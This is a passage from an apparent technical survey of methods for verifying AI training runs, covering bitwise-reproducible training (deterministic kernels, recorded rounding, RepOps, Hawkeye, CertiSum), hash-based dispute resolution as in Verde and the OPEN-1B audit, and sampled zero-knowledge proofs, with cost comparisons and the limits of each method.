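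The case for tolerances is mostly practical. Jia and colleagues' scheme leaves the training algorithm and the model unchanged and only adds record-keeping. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for checking neural network computations, likewise keeps the ordinary kernels and their speed. It sets a tolerance for each operation from theoretical rounding limits and measured errors, then narrows any dispute to a single operation, so small differences build up less before the comparison.

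Exact matching, by contrast, slows down the training itself. For Xia and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model, deterministic training with full record-keeping took 13% to 50% longer, depending on the length of the texts. This slowdown affects the whole run, even if the verifier checks only a few steps.

A tolerance is often good enough to detect skipped work, because leaving out a substantial part of an interval usually causes an error much larger than rounding. It is much less convincing as protection against a few poisoned examples. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that any check that uses much less compute than the original training is nearly certain to miss a change to only a few data points. This also applies to exact checks if the verifier checks only a sample of the intervals. In the SciCheck experiments, the chance of drawing any particular interval was between 1.5% and 12%, and setting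 the tolerance to zero would not have raised it.

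## Making a step repeat bit for bit

If a verifier requires identical bits, a dishonest trainer has no tolerance to exploit, but honest replays must also match exactly. How hard that is depends on what differs between the original run and the replay. On the same machine, a fixed reduction order is usually enough. If the replay uses fewer GPUs or another manufacturer's chips, the trainer or the verifier also has to change how the arithmetic works.

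### Deterministic modes on one set-up

PyTorch's deterministic mode makes each operation use an implementation that repeats exactly, or stops the program with an error if PyTorch doesn't have one. The user still has to set the random seeds and switch off the autotuner that picks convolution kernels by timing them. The mode doesn't control kernels from other libraries, and PyTorch's developers don't promise identical results across versions of PyTorch or across platforms.

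Large training runs combine several libraries, each with its own settings. vLLM's *Reproducibility* gives instructions for a reinforcement-learning system that trains with Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for large language models. The user has to:

- uninstall FlashAttention 3, a fast attention library
- switch on Megatron's own deterministic mode
- make the GPUs always combine their numbers in a ring, instead of letting the communication software choose a pattern
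- forbid kernels without a fixed order in another NVIDIA library
- fix the amount of scratch memory for cuBLAS, because its choice of method can otherwise vary when several operations run at once

A trainer who forgets one of these settings may not notice, because training otherwise runs normally. It makes sense to replay a few steps and compare hashes before starting a long run.

How much determinism slows training varies widely. AMD says fixing the seeds alone adds little overhead, but that doesn't fix the order of addition. Rhyner and colleagues' timings on AMD's MI350X allow a rough estimate of how much PyTorch's deterministic mode slows training. With large inputs, their own method took at least 0.81 times as long as ordinary BF16 training in every configuration, but in one configuration it took 0.59 times as long as deterministic BF16 training. The deterministic mode must therefore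 have made training take more than a third longer in that configuration. With small inputs and tensor parallelism, the mode made almost no difference to the training time.

Kernels designed to be deterministic from the start can be much faster. In October 2026, NVIDIA published a guide to bitwise-deterministic training with Megatron Core, the library underlying Megatron-LM. Rhyner and colleagues list the overhead of this deterministic training as 2% over non-deterministic execution, for training in 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Repeated runs with the same configuration are guaranteed to match bit for bit, but the guarantee doesn't hold if the batch size, layout or hardware changes.

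*DeepSeek-V4* also describes custom deterministic kernels and reports minimal performance overhead. Its developers wanted pre-training, later training and everyday use of the model to agree bit for bit, so they added batch invariance, which means that a token's result doesn't depend on its position in the batch. Neither NVIDIA's cuBLAS nor split-K, which divides one long sum among several processors, can provide this.

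Batch invariance would help a verifier whose machine can process only a few examples at a time, because each example's forward pass would stay the same. It doesn't guarantee identical weights, because splitting the batch into smaller portions still changes how the gradient sum is grouped.

Using the same model of GPU may not be enough to repeat a step exactly if several users share the chip. *Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with Vitamin-E* (2026) warns that an operation's output bits can depend on how much of the chip it gets at that moment, and so on what unrelated users are running. A verifier who rents part of a cloud GPU could therefore wrongly reject an honest trainer's work, so renting the whole chip is safer.

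### Changing the number of GPUs

A replay on fewer GPUs first needs the same batches. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a data loader for TorchTitan, PyTorch's software for training large models. The loader prepares text during training and keeps each global batch (the batch for all GPUs together) identical when the number of GPUs changes, as long as the data recipe stays the same. This prevents the largest possible error, training on the wrong examples, but doesn't make the GPUs add their gradients in the same order.

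One way to fix that order is to make it independent of the number of GPUs. Suppose the original run used eight data-parallel GPUs and the verifier has two. Each of the verifier's GPUs can do the work of four original GPUs in turn, keeping the four partial gradients separate. The verifier then adds all eight in the original order. If each GPU added its own four partial gradients first, the grouping would change, which might change the last digits of the result.

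According to Rhyner and colleagues, EasyScale, a 2023 system, keeps results identical when the number of data-parallel GPUs changes, with an overhead below 1%. For convolutional networks, a common type of image model, the overhead rises to 236% when results must also match across different types of GPU. Another system, TBIK, keeps results identical across degrees of tensor parallelism with an overhead of 22% to 63%, but its developers built it for running models, not training them. Most methods that fix the order cover only certain layout changes, so a trainer who wants to allow replays on a smaller cluster has to decide in advance which changes to support.

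### Recording which way values round

Different types of GPU add numbers in different orders, even in deterministic mode. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues proposed a method that lets each GPU keep its own order. The trainer calculates in a more precise format than the model needs, such as FP64, which keeps about 16 significant digits. The trainer then rounds the result of each intermediate computation, such as a convolution or a normalisation, to FP32. Differences between GPUs start in the last digits of the FP64 values, so rounding usually removes them.

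Rounding FP64 results to FP32 fails to make them identical when they lie on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if the trainer's GPU calculates 2.4999 and the verifier's calculates 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 for the trainer and 3 for the verifier. Such cases are rare for any single value but likely somewhere in a large network. If two GPUs' FP64 results differ by one part in $10^{14}$, and neighbouring FP32 values are one part in $10^7$ apart, the chance that a boundary falls between the two results is about one in ten million. A step with 100 million intermediate values would then have about ten mismatches, and later steps could enlarge them.

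Srivastava and colleagues therefore have the trainer record the rounding direction so the verifier can copy it. In the example, the trainer records "down", and the verifier rounds 2.5001 down to 2 as well.

Copying every direction would cause new errors. Suppose the trainer calculates 2.9999 and rounds up to 3, while the verifier calculates 3.0001. Both would round to 3 without help, but a verifier who copied "up" would get 4. The trainer should therefore record nothing when a value is already close to the number it rounds to. The procedure is:

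1. Calculate the value in FP64.
2. Find the nearest FP32 value and the distance to it.
3. If the distance is above a threshold, record whether the value rounds up or down.
4. If the distance is below the threshold, record no direction, and let the verifier round as usual.

Srivastava and colleagues require the largest difference between any two GPUs to be smaller than the spacing of the rounded values and smaller than twice the threshold. For standard operations in FP64, they found that a threshold above a quarter of the FP32 spacing was sufficient. If values are spread evenly between neighbouring FP32 numbers, half of them must be recorded when the threshold is a quarter of the spacing. Raising it to 0.45 of the spacing reduces this to a tenth and still leaves plenty of room around the rounding boundary for differences as small as those in FP64. Srivastava and colleagues therefore adapt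 the threshold to keep the log small.

The tests used ResNet-50, with 23 million weights, and GPT-2, with 117 million, on an A40, a TITAN Xp and an RTX 2080 Ti. These were the same three GPU types on which the weights had drifted apart under PyTorch's deterministic settings. With recorded rounding, training in FP32 matched exactly across all three. Comparing weights after every step, as in proof-of-learning, would have needed more than 140 times as much storage.

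Arun and colleagues give the log's size as 18 megabytes per step for GPT-2, though they attribute the figure to a version with 1.5 billion weights. At that rate, the log for 10,000 steps would take up 180 gigabytes. They also cite a slowdown of 1.2 to 1.4 times for GPT-2 but don't name the baseline. The baseline matters because the three GPUs in the test do FP64 arithmetic at a small fraction of their FP32 speed. If the baseline already used FP64, the slowdown relative to ordinary FP32 training would be much larger.

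The exact match also requires the differences to stay within the extra digits, and Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees this. When large terms cancel, even FP64 can lose most of its accurate digits.

If the verifier followed every log entry without checking it, a dishonest trainer could shift any recorded value by one FP32 increment. The verifier could prevent most of this by following an entry only when the replayed value is very close to a rounding boundary.

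### One order on every chip

Arun and colleagues avoid the log by using the same order of addition on every chip. Their library, RepOps, replaces common neural network operations, including matrix multiplication and the exponential function. They developed it at Gensyn, which works on training models across computers owned by different people.

Each number in a matrix product is a separate sum, and only the order of addition within each sum affects the result. RepOps therefore computes many sums in parallel but adds the terms of each one in sequence. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices produces about a million outputs, which is enough to keep a GPU busy. For two 256 × 256 matrices there are only 65,536, and the multiplication takes about three times as long as usual.

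For large matrices, the paper's own figures for the extra time range from under 30% to 70%, so its measurements on complete models are more useful. They compare RepOps with PyTorch using cuDNN, NVIDIA's standard library of neural network operations, with both running in FP32:

| Task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4, 16 GB | 258% |
| Training DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
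| Training Llama 1B | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Training Llama 1B | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 8B with LoRA | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

An increase of 374% means training takes almost five times as long. Arun and colleagues tested several batch sizes and report the result for the slowest one. DistilBERT's overhead is high partly because it uses operations they had not optimised. On Llama 1B, the larger GPU has far less overhead, which they attribute to its greater memory and bandwidth.

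Few developers now train large language models entirely in FP32, so the slowdown in practice may be larger than the table suggests. According to Badash and colleagues, the matrix units in NVIDIA's A100 and H100 can do some calculations at least ten times as fast as the chips' ordinary cores. RepOps can't use these units in the same way, because it adds one product at a time and they add several at once. A trainer who switched from BF16 on the matrix units to RepOps would lose that speed as well.

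The published benchmarks measure speed. As evidence that the bits match, Arun and colleagues present a demonstration in which some Llama models give the same results on a CPU and a GPU. RepOps works on only one GPU per set-up, and they leave training across several GPUs to future work. Extending RepOps to several GPUs would require them to divide each operation the same way every time and combine their results in the same order.

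### Simulating the trainer's chip

RepOps and recorded rounding both slow down training, even if nobody later checks it. Badash and colleagues put all the extra work on the verifier instead. The trainer uses ordinary GPU kernels, and the verifier uses a CPU to run Hawkeye, software that imitates the matrix units in the trainer's GPU.

NVIDIA doesn't publish every detail of these circuits, so Badash and colleagues inferred the rest from the results of carefully chosen multiplications. To find the order of addition, they filled one group of terms with large numbers that cancelled, such as $2^{20}$ and $-2^{20}$, and set every term outside the group to $2^{-20}$. They recorded the result, then repeated the multiplication with zeros in place of the large numbers.

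The two results are identical if the chip adds the group separately, because the large numbers cancel before the chip combines them with the tiny ones. The results differ if the chip adds a tiny number while a large one is still in the sum, because the tiny number is lost. Testing every possible group of the 16 products showed which ones the chip adds together first.

Another test showed how the chip rounds. It added 1, −1 and one tiny product in the same sum, so the exact answer was the tiny product. On the Ampere generation, the smallest product that gave a nonzero result was $2^{-24}$. A product three-quarters as large gave 0. Rounding to the nearest value would have given $2^{-24}$, so the chip must have cut off the extra digits.

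They used similar tests to find out when the chip normalizes numbers and how it handles subnormals and overflow. In one BF16 test, an intermediate value exceeded the largest FP32 value, but the chip still gave the right answer because a later term brought the total back into range. A simulator that did every calculation in standard FP32 would have got plus infinity for one product and minus infinity for another, and their sum is undefined.

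The simulators cover three generations of NVIDIA GPUs and the FP16, BF16 and FP8 formats. The 100,000 random products they matched exactly were of 16 by 16 matrices, the size these circuits handle in one instruction. To reproduce a larger product from a commercial library, the verifier also has to know how the library divides the sum into blocks and in what order it adds them, so knowing the type of GPU is not enough if the library's choice of kernel is secret.

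The simulation is slow. On an Apple M4 Pro, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took 40.6 to 52.5 seconds, depending on the format and the simulated chip. An A100 can do this in under a millisecond. Badash and colleagues argue that a verifier can tolerate slow execution because one reproduction is enough.

That is reasonable for a single operation but not for a large training step. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so one step of an 8-billion-weight model on 4,096 tokens takes about as much arithmetic as 1,400 of these products. At 50 seconds per product, simulating the step would take about 20 hours, and large training runs often use millions of tokens per step. Badash and colleagues suggest that a simulator running on a GPU could be faster, but they have not built one.

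Hawkeye also can't yet replay a complete step of any size. Someone would still have to work out the details of attention and convolution, and Badash and colleagues have not built the simulators into a model. For now, Hawkeye is most useful for settling a disagreement about a single matrix product.

### Sums that never round

Different orders of addition give different answers only because the computer rounds along the way. If every intermediate total is exact, the answer is the same for all orders, layouts and chips. General methods for exact addition have existed for years, but they can make matrix multiplication up to 16 times slower, according to Rhyner and colleagues. In November 2026, they published a much faster method, CertiSum, for training in the 4-bit format MXFP4.

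The method relies on how few values MXFP4 can represent. Before scaling, each value is a multiple of 0.5 no larger than 6, and each block's scale is a power of two. Dividing a row of such numbers by half the row's smallest scale turns them all into whole numbers. If every block has the same scale, the largest whole number is 12, and the largest product of two of them is 144.

Call the whole numbers in the two rows $a_k$ and $b_k$. Multiplying the rows means adding up the products $a_kb_k$. FP32 can hold every whole number up to $2^{24}$, so no order of addition can cause rounding if

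$$T = \sum_k |a_k b_k| < 2^{24}$$

The absolute values matter because large positive and negative products might cancel in the final answer but not in every intermediate total. No partial sum can be larger than $T$, whichever products the chip adds first. The differences between manufacturers' matrix units stop mattering too, because there are no extra digits for them to cut off or round. (The numbers must also stay within FP32's range of magnitudes, which CertiSum checks separately.)

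With equal scales, a sum of 4,096 products can't exceed 4,096 × 144, or 589,824, which is far below the limit of 16,777,216. With unequal scales, the sum can exceed the limit. If one block in each row has a scale 1,024 times the smallest, and the two blocks line up, a single product can reach 151 million. The chip's result may still be correct, but the condition no longer guarantees it.

Calculating $T$ for each output would take about as much work as the original multiplication. Rhyner and colleagues instead calculate three numbers for each row while converting it to MXFP4: the sum of the absolute values $L$, the largest absolute value $M$ and the sum of squares $Q$. Then

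$$T \le L_a M_b \qquad\quad T \le L_b M_a \qquad\quad T^2 \le Q_a Q_b$$

For example, if the rows are (1, 2, 12) and (4, 3, 1), $T$ is 4 + 6 + 12 = 22. The three limits on $T$ are 15 × 4 = 60, 8 × 12 = 96 and the square root of 149 × 26, or about 62. The smallest, 60, is nearly three times $T$, but checking one output takes the same few operations however long the rows are.

If this limit is too loose to prove that the result is exact, CertiSum computes tighter ones. The first applies the same formulas to each block of 32 numbers and adds up the results. The next multiplies the matrices again using the absolute values of their entries, which measures $T$ almost directly. If that limit is also too loose, CertiSum recalculates the output exactly by splitting the sum into shorter pieces that pass the test, by adding in FP64 or, as a last resort, by using multiword integers.

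In 200 steps of training Qwen3-8B-Base on web text, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of matrix outputs. But CertiSum skips the fast method for attention and for nearly all the products that give the weights' gradients, because these seldom pass the test. It sends them straight to the slower exact kernels, which do 46% to 68% of the matrix arithmetic in a step.

A new layout can change the MXFP4 blocks and their scales, so exact addition alone doesn't make results independent of the layout. Rhyner and colleagues assign each number to a block by its position in the complete matrix, so its scale stays the same on any number of chips. The chips also keep their partial sums exact until they have combined them all. In attention, which ends with a division, they sum the numerator and denominator exactly and round only after dividing.

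Even with exact sums, every layout needs the same batch, starting state and random choices. Functions such as the exponential must also give the same bits on every chip.

Rhyner and colleagues tested CertiSum in two experiments with Qwen3-8B-Base, each with 200 steps on web text and 200 on computer code. In the first, they trained on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, using one GPU and then four of each. The losses, the fingerprints of the numbers at each step, and the hashes of the final weights and optimizer state were all identical. With each manufacturer's standard software, the losses differed by up to 13% on web text and 20% on code.

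The second experiment changed the layout every 40 steps. Its losses matched those of an uninterrupted one-GPU run throughout, as did its saved weights and optimizer states. Without exact addition, the losses differed by up to 4.2% on web text and 3.0% on code.

The comparison between manufacturers used a four-GPU layout that didn't split any sums, and the layouts that did split sums ran only on AMD hardware. The mathematics implies that a run with split sums on NVIDIA chips would match as well, but the experiments didn't test this. No test used more than four GPUs or lasted longer than 200 steps, so the tests could have missed a rare software bug that appears only in larger or longer runs.

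With large inputs, each training step took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than with a version of the same software that allowed rounding. With smaller inputs, it took 15.4% to 77.3% longer, probably because the checks take a fixed amount of time, which is a larger share of a shorter step. These timings are for three models with 8 to 14 billion weights, on one to four AMD GPUs.

The slowdown also depends on the training text. Steps took 16% to 22% longer on computer code than on web text, while ordinary MXFP4 and BF16 step times changed by less than 0.5%. Most of the increase came from checking and recalculating outputs. Someone who measured the slowdown on one dataset could therefore underestimate it for another.

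CertiSum doesn't help a verifier check a model already trained in BF16, because the trainer has to choose the method before training. Choosing it also means training in 4 bits, which affects the model itself. Extending the method to BF16 would be hard, because the product of two BF16 numbers can have 16 significant binary digits, which leaves only eight spare in FP32. Each BF16 number also has its own power of two instead of sharing one with its block, so the products vary more in size. Rhyner and colleagues expect the design to work for other formats with shared scales, though less efficiently for 8-bit ones.

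### Comparing the costs

The percentages for different methods are hard to compare because their baselines differ. CertiSum's overhead of up to 60.5% is relative to 4-bit training, which is normally faster than BF16. With large inputs, CertiSum took 0.81 to 1.00 times as long as ordinary BF16 training, so a trainer moving from BF16 might get exact results without losing speed. With small inputs and tensor parallelism, it took 1.05 to 1.36 times as long.

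RepOps has almost the same overhead in its best training result, 67%, but that is measured against FP32 training without the fast matrix units. For a trainer who now uses BF16, RepOps would probably be far slower than CertiSum. For comparison, the table includes OPEN-1B, whose training run others can also replay on different hardware.

| Method | Same bits in a repeated run | Same bits in another layout | Same bits on other hardware | Cost | Baseline |
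|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's deterministic mode | Yes, for operations it covers | No | No | Almost nothing to more than a third more time | Ordinary BF16 training on AMD GPUs |
| Megatron Core | Yes | No | No | 2% more time | Non-deterministic execution |
| DeepSeek-V4's kernels | Yes | Position in the batch only | Not a stated aim | Described as minimal | Not stated |
| EasyScale | Yes | Data parallelism only | Some GPU types | Under 1% more time, or 236% across GPU types | Non-deterministic execution |
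| Recorded rounding | Yes | Not tested | Three NVIDIA types | 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, plus 18 MB per step | Not stated |
| RepOps | Yes | No, one GPU only | Yes, if the chips follow the same FP32 standard | 67% to 374% more training time | PyTorch with cuDNN in FP32 |
| Hawkeye | Matrix products only | No | NVIDIA results on an ordinary processor | Nothing for the trainer; 41 to 53 seconds per large product for the verifier | None (time on an Apple M4 Pro) |
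| OPEN-1B | Yes | Claimed but not tested | Yes | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long | BF16 training |
| CertiSum | Yes | Yes, tested on AMD | Yes, AMD and NVIDIA | 11.8% to 60.5% more time with large inputs | The same MXFP4 software with rounding |

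## Checking a whole training run from exact steps

When a replay gives the same bits as the original run, the verifier can compare hashes instead of weights. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same hash. A trainer can therefore commit to a checkpoint by publishing its hash, without revealing the checkpoint.

Hashes also make it practical to keep a record of every step. A complete OPEN-1B checkpoint takes about 16 gigabytes, so saving one after each of the run's 80,957 steps would take 1.3 petabytes. The hashes take 2.6 megabytes in total, at 32 bytes each.

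### Combining hashes in a Merkle tree

A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. Suppose four checkpoints have the hashes a, b, c and d. The trainer hashes a and b together to get e, hashes c and d together to get f, and hashes e and f together to get the root. Changing one bit of any checkpoint changes the root.

To prove that c belongs to the tree, the trainer only needs to supply d and e. The verifier hashes c with d to get f, hashes e with f, and compares the result with the published root. For a tree of 100,000 checkpoints, the trainer supplies 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. The same method works for training examples or individual weights, so a trainer can reveal one and keep the rest secret.

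The trainer has to publish the root before learning which steps the verifier will check, as Xia and colleagues do with their sealed records. Otherwise, the trainer could prepare a correct record for only those steps.

If the two parties have fixed every source of variation, a hash mismatch shows that one of them departed from the agreed computation. The cause could be cheating, but a faulty chip or the wrong library version also changes the hash.

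### The search for the disputed step

Two parties can use hashes to find where their runs diverged. In Verde, a 2025 scheme by Arun and colleagues, a client gives the same training job to two or more providers. If they return the same final hash, the client accepts the result. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power, who may be the client, works out who is wrong.

The simplest search halves the range each time. Suppose the run has 100,000 steps. The providers agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one, so they must go from agreeing to disagreeing at one step or more. The referee asks both for their hash after step 50,000. If the hashes match, the second half contains such a step, and if they differ, the first half does. After 17 rounds, only one step remains, because $2^{17}$ is 131,072, which is more than 100,000. A dishonest provider can invent hashes, but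 that only changes which step the search finds.

Srivastava and colleagues use this halving search to settle disputes between a trainer and an auditor who has retrained the model. Arun and colleagues reduce the number of rounds by having each provider send up to about 100 hashes at once. The providers save $N$ evenly spaced checkpoints during training. Once the referee finds the first interval that ends in disagreement, they rerun that interval, save $N$ checkpoints within it, and repeat the process until the interval is a single step. The share of the training that each provider has to rerun is at most

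$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

For a run of 100,000 steps on a model with 8 billion weights in FP32, the choice of $N$ has these effects:

| Checkpoints per round | Rounds | Training to rerun | Storage for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | about 100% | 64 GB |
| 20 | 4 | 5.3% | 640 GB |
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% | 3.2 TB |

Saving Adam's averages as well would triple the storage. The providers could avoid the reruns by hashing the state after every step, but hashing an 8-billion-weight model and its averages took Arun and colleagues about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor. Hashing 100,000 states one after another would take about 17 days.

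The referee could settle the dispute by replaying the one remaining step, but this may need more memory than the referee has. Verde therefore divides the step into operations, such as matrix products, covering the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer. Each provider lists the operations in an agreed order, with hashes of each one's inputs and outputs. The root of a Merkle tree over this list also serves as the checkpoint's hash in the earlier search, so a provider can't switch to a different list later.

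The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ. What happens next depends on the difference:

- If the providers list different operations or connect them differently, the referee checks the client's description of the model.
- If an input differs, the referee traces where it came from. For an input from the starting checkpoint, only the honest provider can supply hashes that lead to the agreed root. For an input from an earlier operation, the providers have already agreed on that operation's output, so the referee checks which input matches it.
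- If only the output differs, the referee obtains the inputs and recomputes the operation.

The referee has to do some of the model's arithmetic only when an output differs. Arun and colleagues estimate that running one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

The client pays for the training at least twice, and at least one provider has to be honest, because the referee accepts one of the results even if all the providers are dishonest. The referee and every honest provider must also get identical bits, or the referee could blame an honest provider for a rounding difference. Arun and colleagues built RepOps to make the bits identical.

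### OPEN-1B

Verde requires at least two parties to run the whole job. OPEN-1B, which Gensyn released in September 2026, lets people who have never trained a model check parts of a finished run. The model has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs in six machines. Gensyn published the data, the training code, hashes for every step, a checkpoint every 100 steps, and software that can replay any step on a single device, such as a consumer NVIDIA card, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor.

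To replay a step, that device has to do the work of all 48 GPUs in turn. It first needs the same batch. The order of the training text depends only on the random seed, 42, and not on the number of machines, so the device can calculate which text each GPU received.

It then has to add the gradients in the same order as the cluster. For most of the run, each GPU processed six groups of four sequences per step. It added up its six gradients, and the eight GPUs in each machine added their totals in a fixed order. If $M_1$ to $M_6$ are the totals from the six machines, the final sum was

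$$\left[(M_1 + M_2) + (M_3 + M_4)\right] + (M_5 + M_6)$$

The replaying device calculates these totals one at a time and combines two blocks as soon as both are ready. It therefore never has to keep more than three full gradients at once, and it can store on disk any that it has not yet combined.

When an average requires dividing by six, an ordinary processor does the division, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6, so the last digit of the result can differ. OPEN-1B uses the multiplication everywhere.

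An exact replay can also reproduce decisions that depend on the gradient. Training skipped five updates when the gradient's length exceeded 5, which happened twice. The replay computes the same length to the last bit, so it skips the same updates. The length also reached 7.06 at step 247, but this was during warm-up and didn't trigger a skip, so the replay has to apply the same exception.

**The cost of training.** Training took 27.8 days of active running time, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. The developers compared its speed with that of ordinary PyTorch software for the same design:

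| Software | Tokens per second, one machine | Tokens per second, six machines | Slowdown on six machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, BF16 | 288,000 | 1,136,000 | – |
| Reproducible, BF16 | 23,600 | 129,100 | 8.8 times |
| Reproducible, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 | 5.2 times |
| Reproducible, 8-bit, hashing every step | 40,000 | 169,400 | 6.7 times |

The released run used the settings in the last row. At PyTorch's speed, the same 400 billion tokens would have taken about four days. Hashing took about six seconds of a typical 28-second step, because the software moved the data off the GPU first. The developers expect to remove nearly all of this time by hashing on the GPU.

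The developers chose 8-bit arithmetic for most of the matrix products because reproducible BF16 was too slow. By the end of training, the loss differed from the BF16 PyTorch version's by about 0.2, presumably for the worse, which would mean that the model gives the correct next token about 18% less probability on average. Slow training also limited how much text the model could be trained on. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, a similar model trained on ten times as many tokens.

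One H100 trains at about 5,300 tokens per second with the reproducible 8-bit software. Most steps have 4.7 million tokens, so replaying one would take roughly 15 minutes. Steps in the last tenth of training are twice as large and would take roughly 30 minutes. A consumer graphics card would probably need several times as long, and an ordinary processor far longer.

A replay has to start from a saved checkpoint, so it makes sense to assign whole intervals of 100 steps. Each interval would take an H100 about 25 hours, or 50 near the end of the run.

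The run has 810 intervals, counting a shorter one at the end, so 810 auditors could cover it by checking one interval each. Together they would use about 2.4 years of H100 time. If every interval matches and each starts from the state where the previous one ended, the auditors have checked the whole path from the initial weights to the final model.

Someone has to assign the intervals to auditors, though. If 810 auditors each picked an interval at random, about 37% of the intervals would remain unchecked, and covering them all would take about 5,900 picks on average. An auditor could also report a match without replaying anything, because the expected hashes are public. Assigning each interval to several unrelated auditors would reduce this risk.

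Gensyn has a commercial interest in such checks. Arun and colleagues describe its network as a market where anyone can offer computing power, from data centres to MacBooks, and buyers need a way to check work done by strangers. Ortega, Decker and Boneville present another Gensyn product, REE, which lets a customer check the output of a model that someone else ran. OPEN-1B depends on RepOps, Gensyn's proprietary library. Outsiders can test whether the hashes match, but a replay on independently written software would be stronger evidence than one that uses RepOps.

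### What a perfect match leaves unproved

If all 810 intervals matched, auditors would know that OPEN-1B's weights came from the declared data, code and starting state, but not whether the data are harmless. The 332 million documents come from four public sources, and the developers relied mainly on the sources' own filtering. If a poisoned web page got through, the replay would train on it too, and the hashes would still match. The developers say an audit makes certain which biases may be present. It identifies the text that could have caused them, but someone still has to find the harmful documents.

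A match also doesn't show that the code works as intended. In an earlier OPEN-1B run, an error in the attention software set part of the gradient to zero. The developers noticed that the gradients were slowly growing after about 116 billion tokens and fixed the error before the released run. An exact replay of the earlier run would have repeated the error and passed every check.

The released run's hashes contain no evidence of the earlier run. Gensyn disclosed it, but another trainer might not. Replaying the published run also wouldn't detect a trainer who trained 50 models with different seeds and published the one with some hidden property, or who published a fully audited model but served customers a different one.

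Matches on replayed steps are weak evidence about the steps that nobody has replayed. If a trainer added undisclosed text to one batch at step 40,000 and trained honestly before and after, the other 809 intervals would still match exactly. An auditor who replayed ten intervals at random would have a 1.2% chance of finding the altered one.

### Proofs for secret data and weights

OPEN-1B's auditors need the data and weights, which many companies keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof would let a trainer show that it had done a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. But Arun and colleagues say that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

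*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes avoiding most of this work by proving only samples of the training. The trainer first publishes Merkle roots for the dataset and the initial weights, and a hash of the model's description. At every training step, the trainer publishes roots for six intermediate results in each layer. A device controlled by the auditor records hashes of the traffic between machines, so that the trainer can't invent a run.

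The auditor later picks a step, one of its intermediate results and some random entries in that result. The trainer reruns the step on GPUs and proves that the chosen entries match the published roots and follow correctly from their inputs. The proof system checks only these entries, so it does not repeat the whole step.

With 4,605 random entries, the chance of missing a deviation that affects 1% of them is

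$$0.99^{4605} \approx 10^{-20}$$

But if the deviation affects only one entry in a million, the same sample has less than a 0.5% chance of including an affected entry. The auditor also has to pick a step where the deviation occurred.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or \$2 million to \$10 million on a \$100 million run. They expect generating and checking the proofs to add a fraction of a percent. An earlier estimate put the overhead of zero-knowledge training at about 500,000 times, but that was for proving the whole computation.

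Most of the estimated overhead comes from making the training deterministic, which added 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. The rest is mainly hashing, at 0.5% to 1.5% assuming optimised software. Simpler hashing software adds 1.6% to 3.3%, which would bring the total to between 3% and 12%. The estimate leaves out tensor parallelism, where current deterministic settings reduce communication bandwidth between GPUs by 64% to 89%.

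Earlier proof systems convert a model to whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a different computation from the one the GPU performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the actual floating-point computation. The circuit in their main text adds one product at a time and rounds to the nearest value after each addition. But Badash and colleagues found that the H100's matrix units add 16 products at once and cut off the extra digits. A proof of the H100's computation would have to reproduce this behaviour.

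Nobody has demonstrated the complete scheme. The existing systems that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues review prove much smaller pieces of work:

- zkLLM proves one forward pass of a 13-billion-weight model in under 15 minutes.
- VeriLoRA proves one LoRA fine-tuning step on a model of that size in about 250 seconds.
- zkDL proves training steps for image networks with tens of millions of weights.

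But they also say that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with even a million weights. They presumably mean a proof of the floating-point arithmetic, since VeriLoRA and zkDL both cover the backward pass using integers. They call producing such a proof the riskiest of 13 open problems, and say that failure would mean redesigning the protocol.

They think a working prototype is possible within about 36 months, but it would not cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, also concludes that verification tools are not ready to enforce a treaty restricting AI training.

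If the scheme worked, a trainer could prove that a run stayed below a limit on total computation, such as the threshold of $10^{25}$ operations in the EU's AI Act, without revealing the model's design. The proof would cover only that run, so regulators would still need another way to find undeclared training on other machines.
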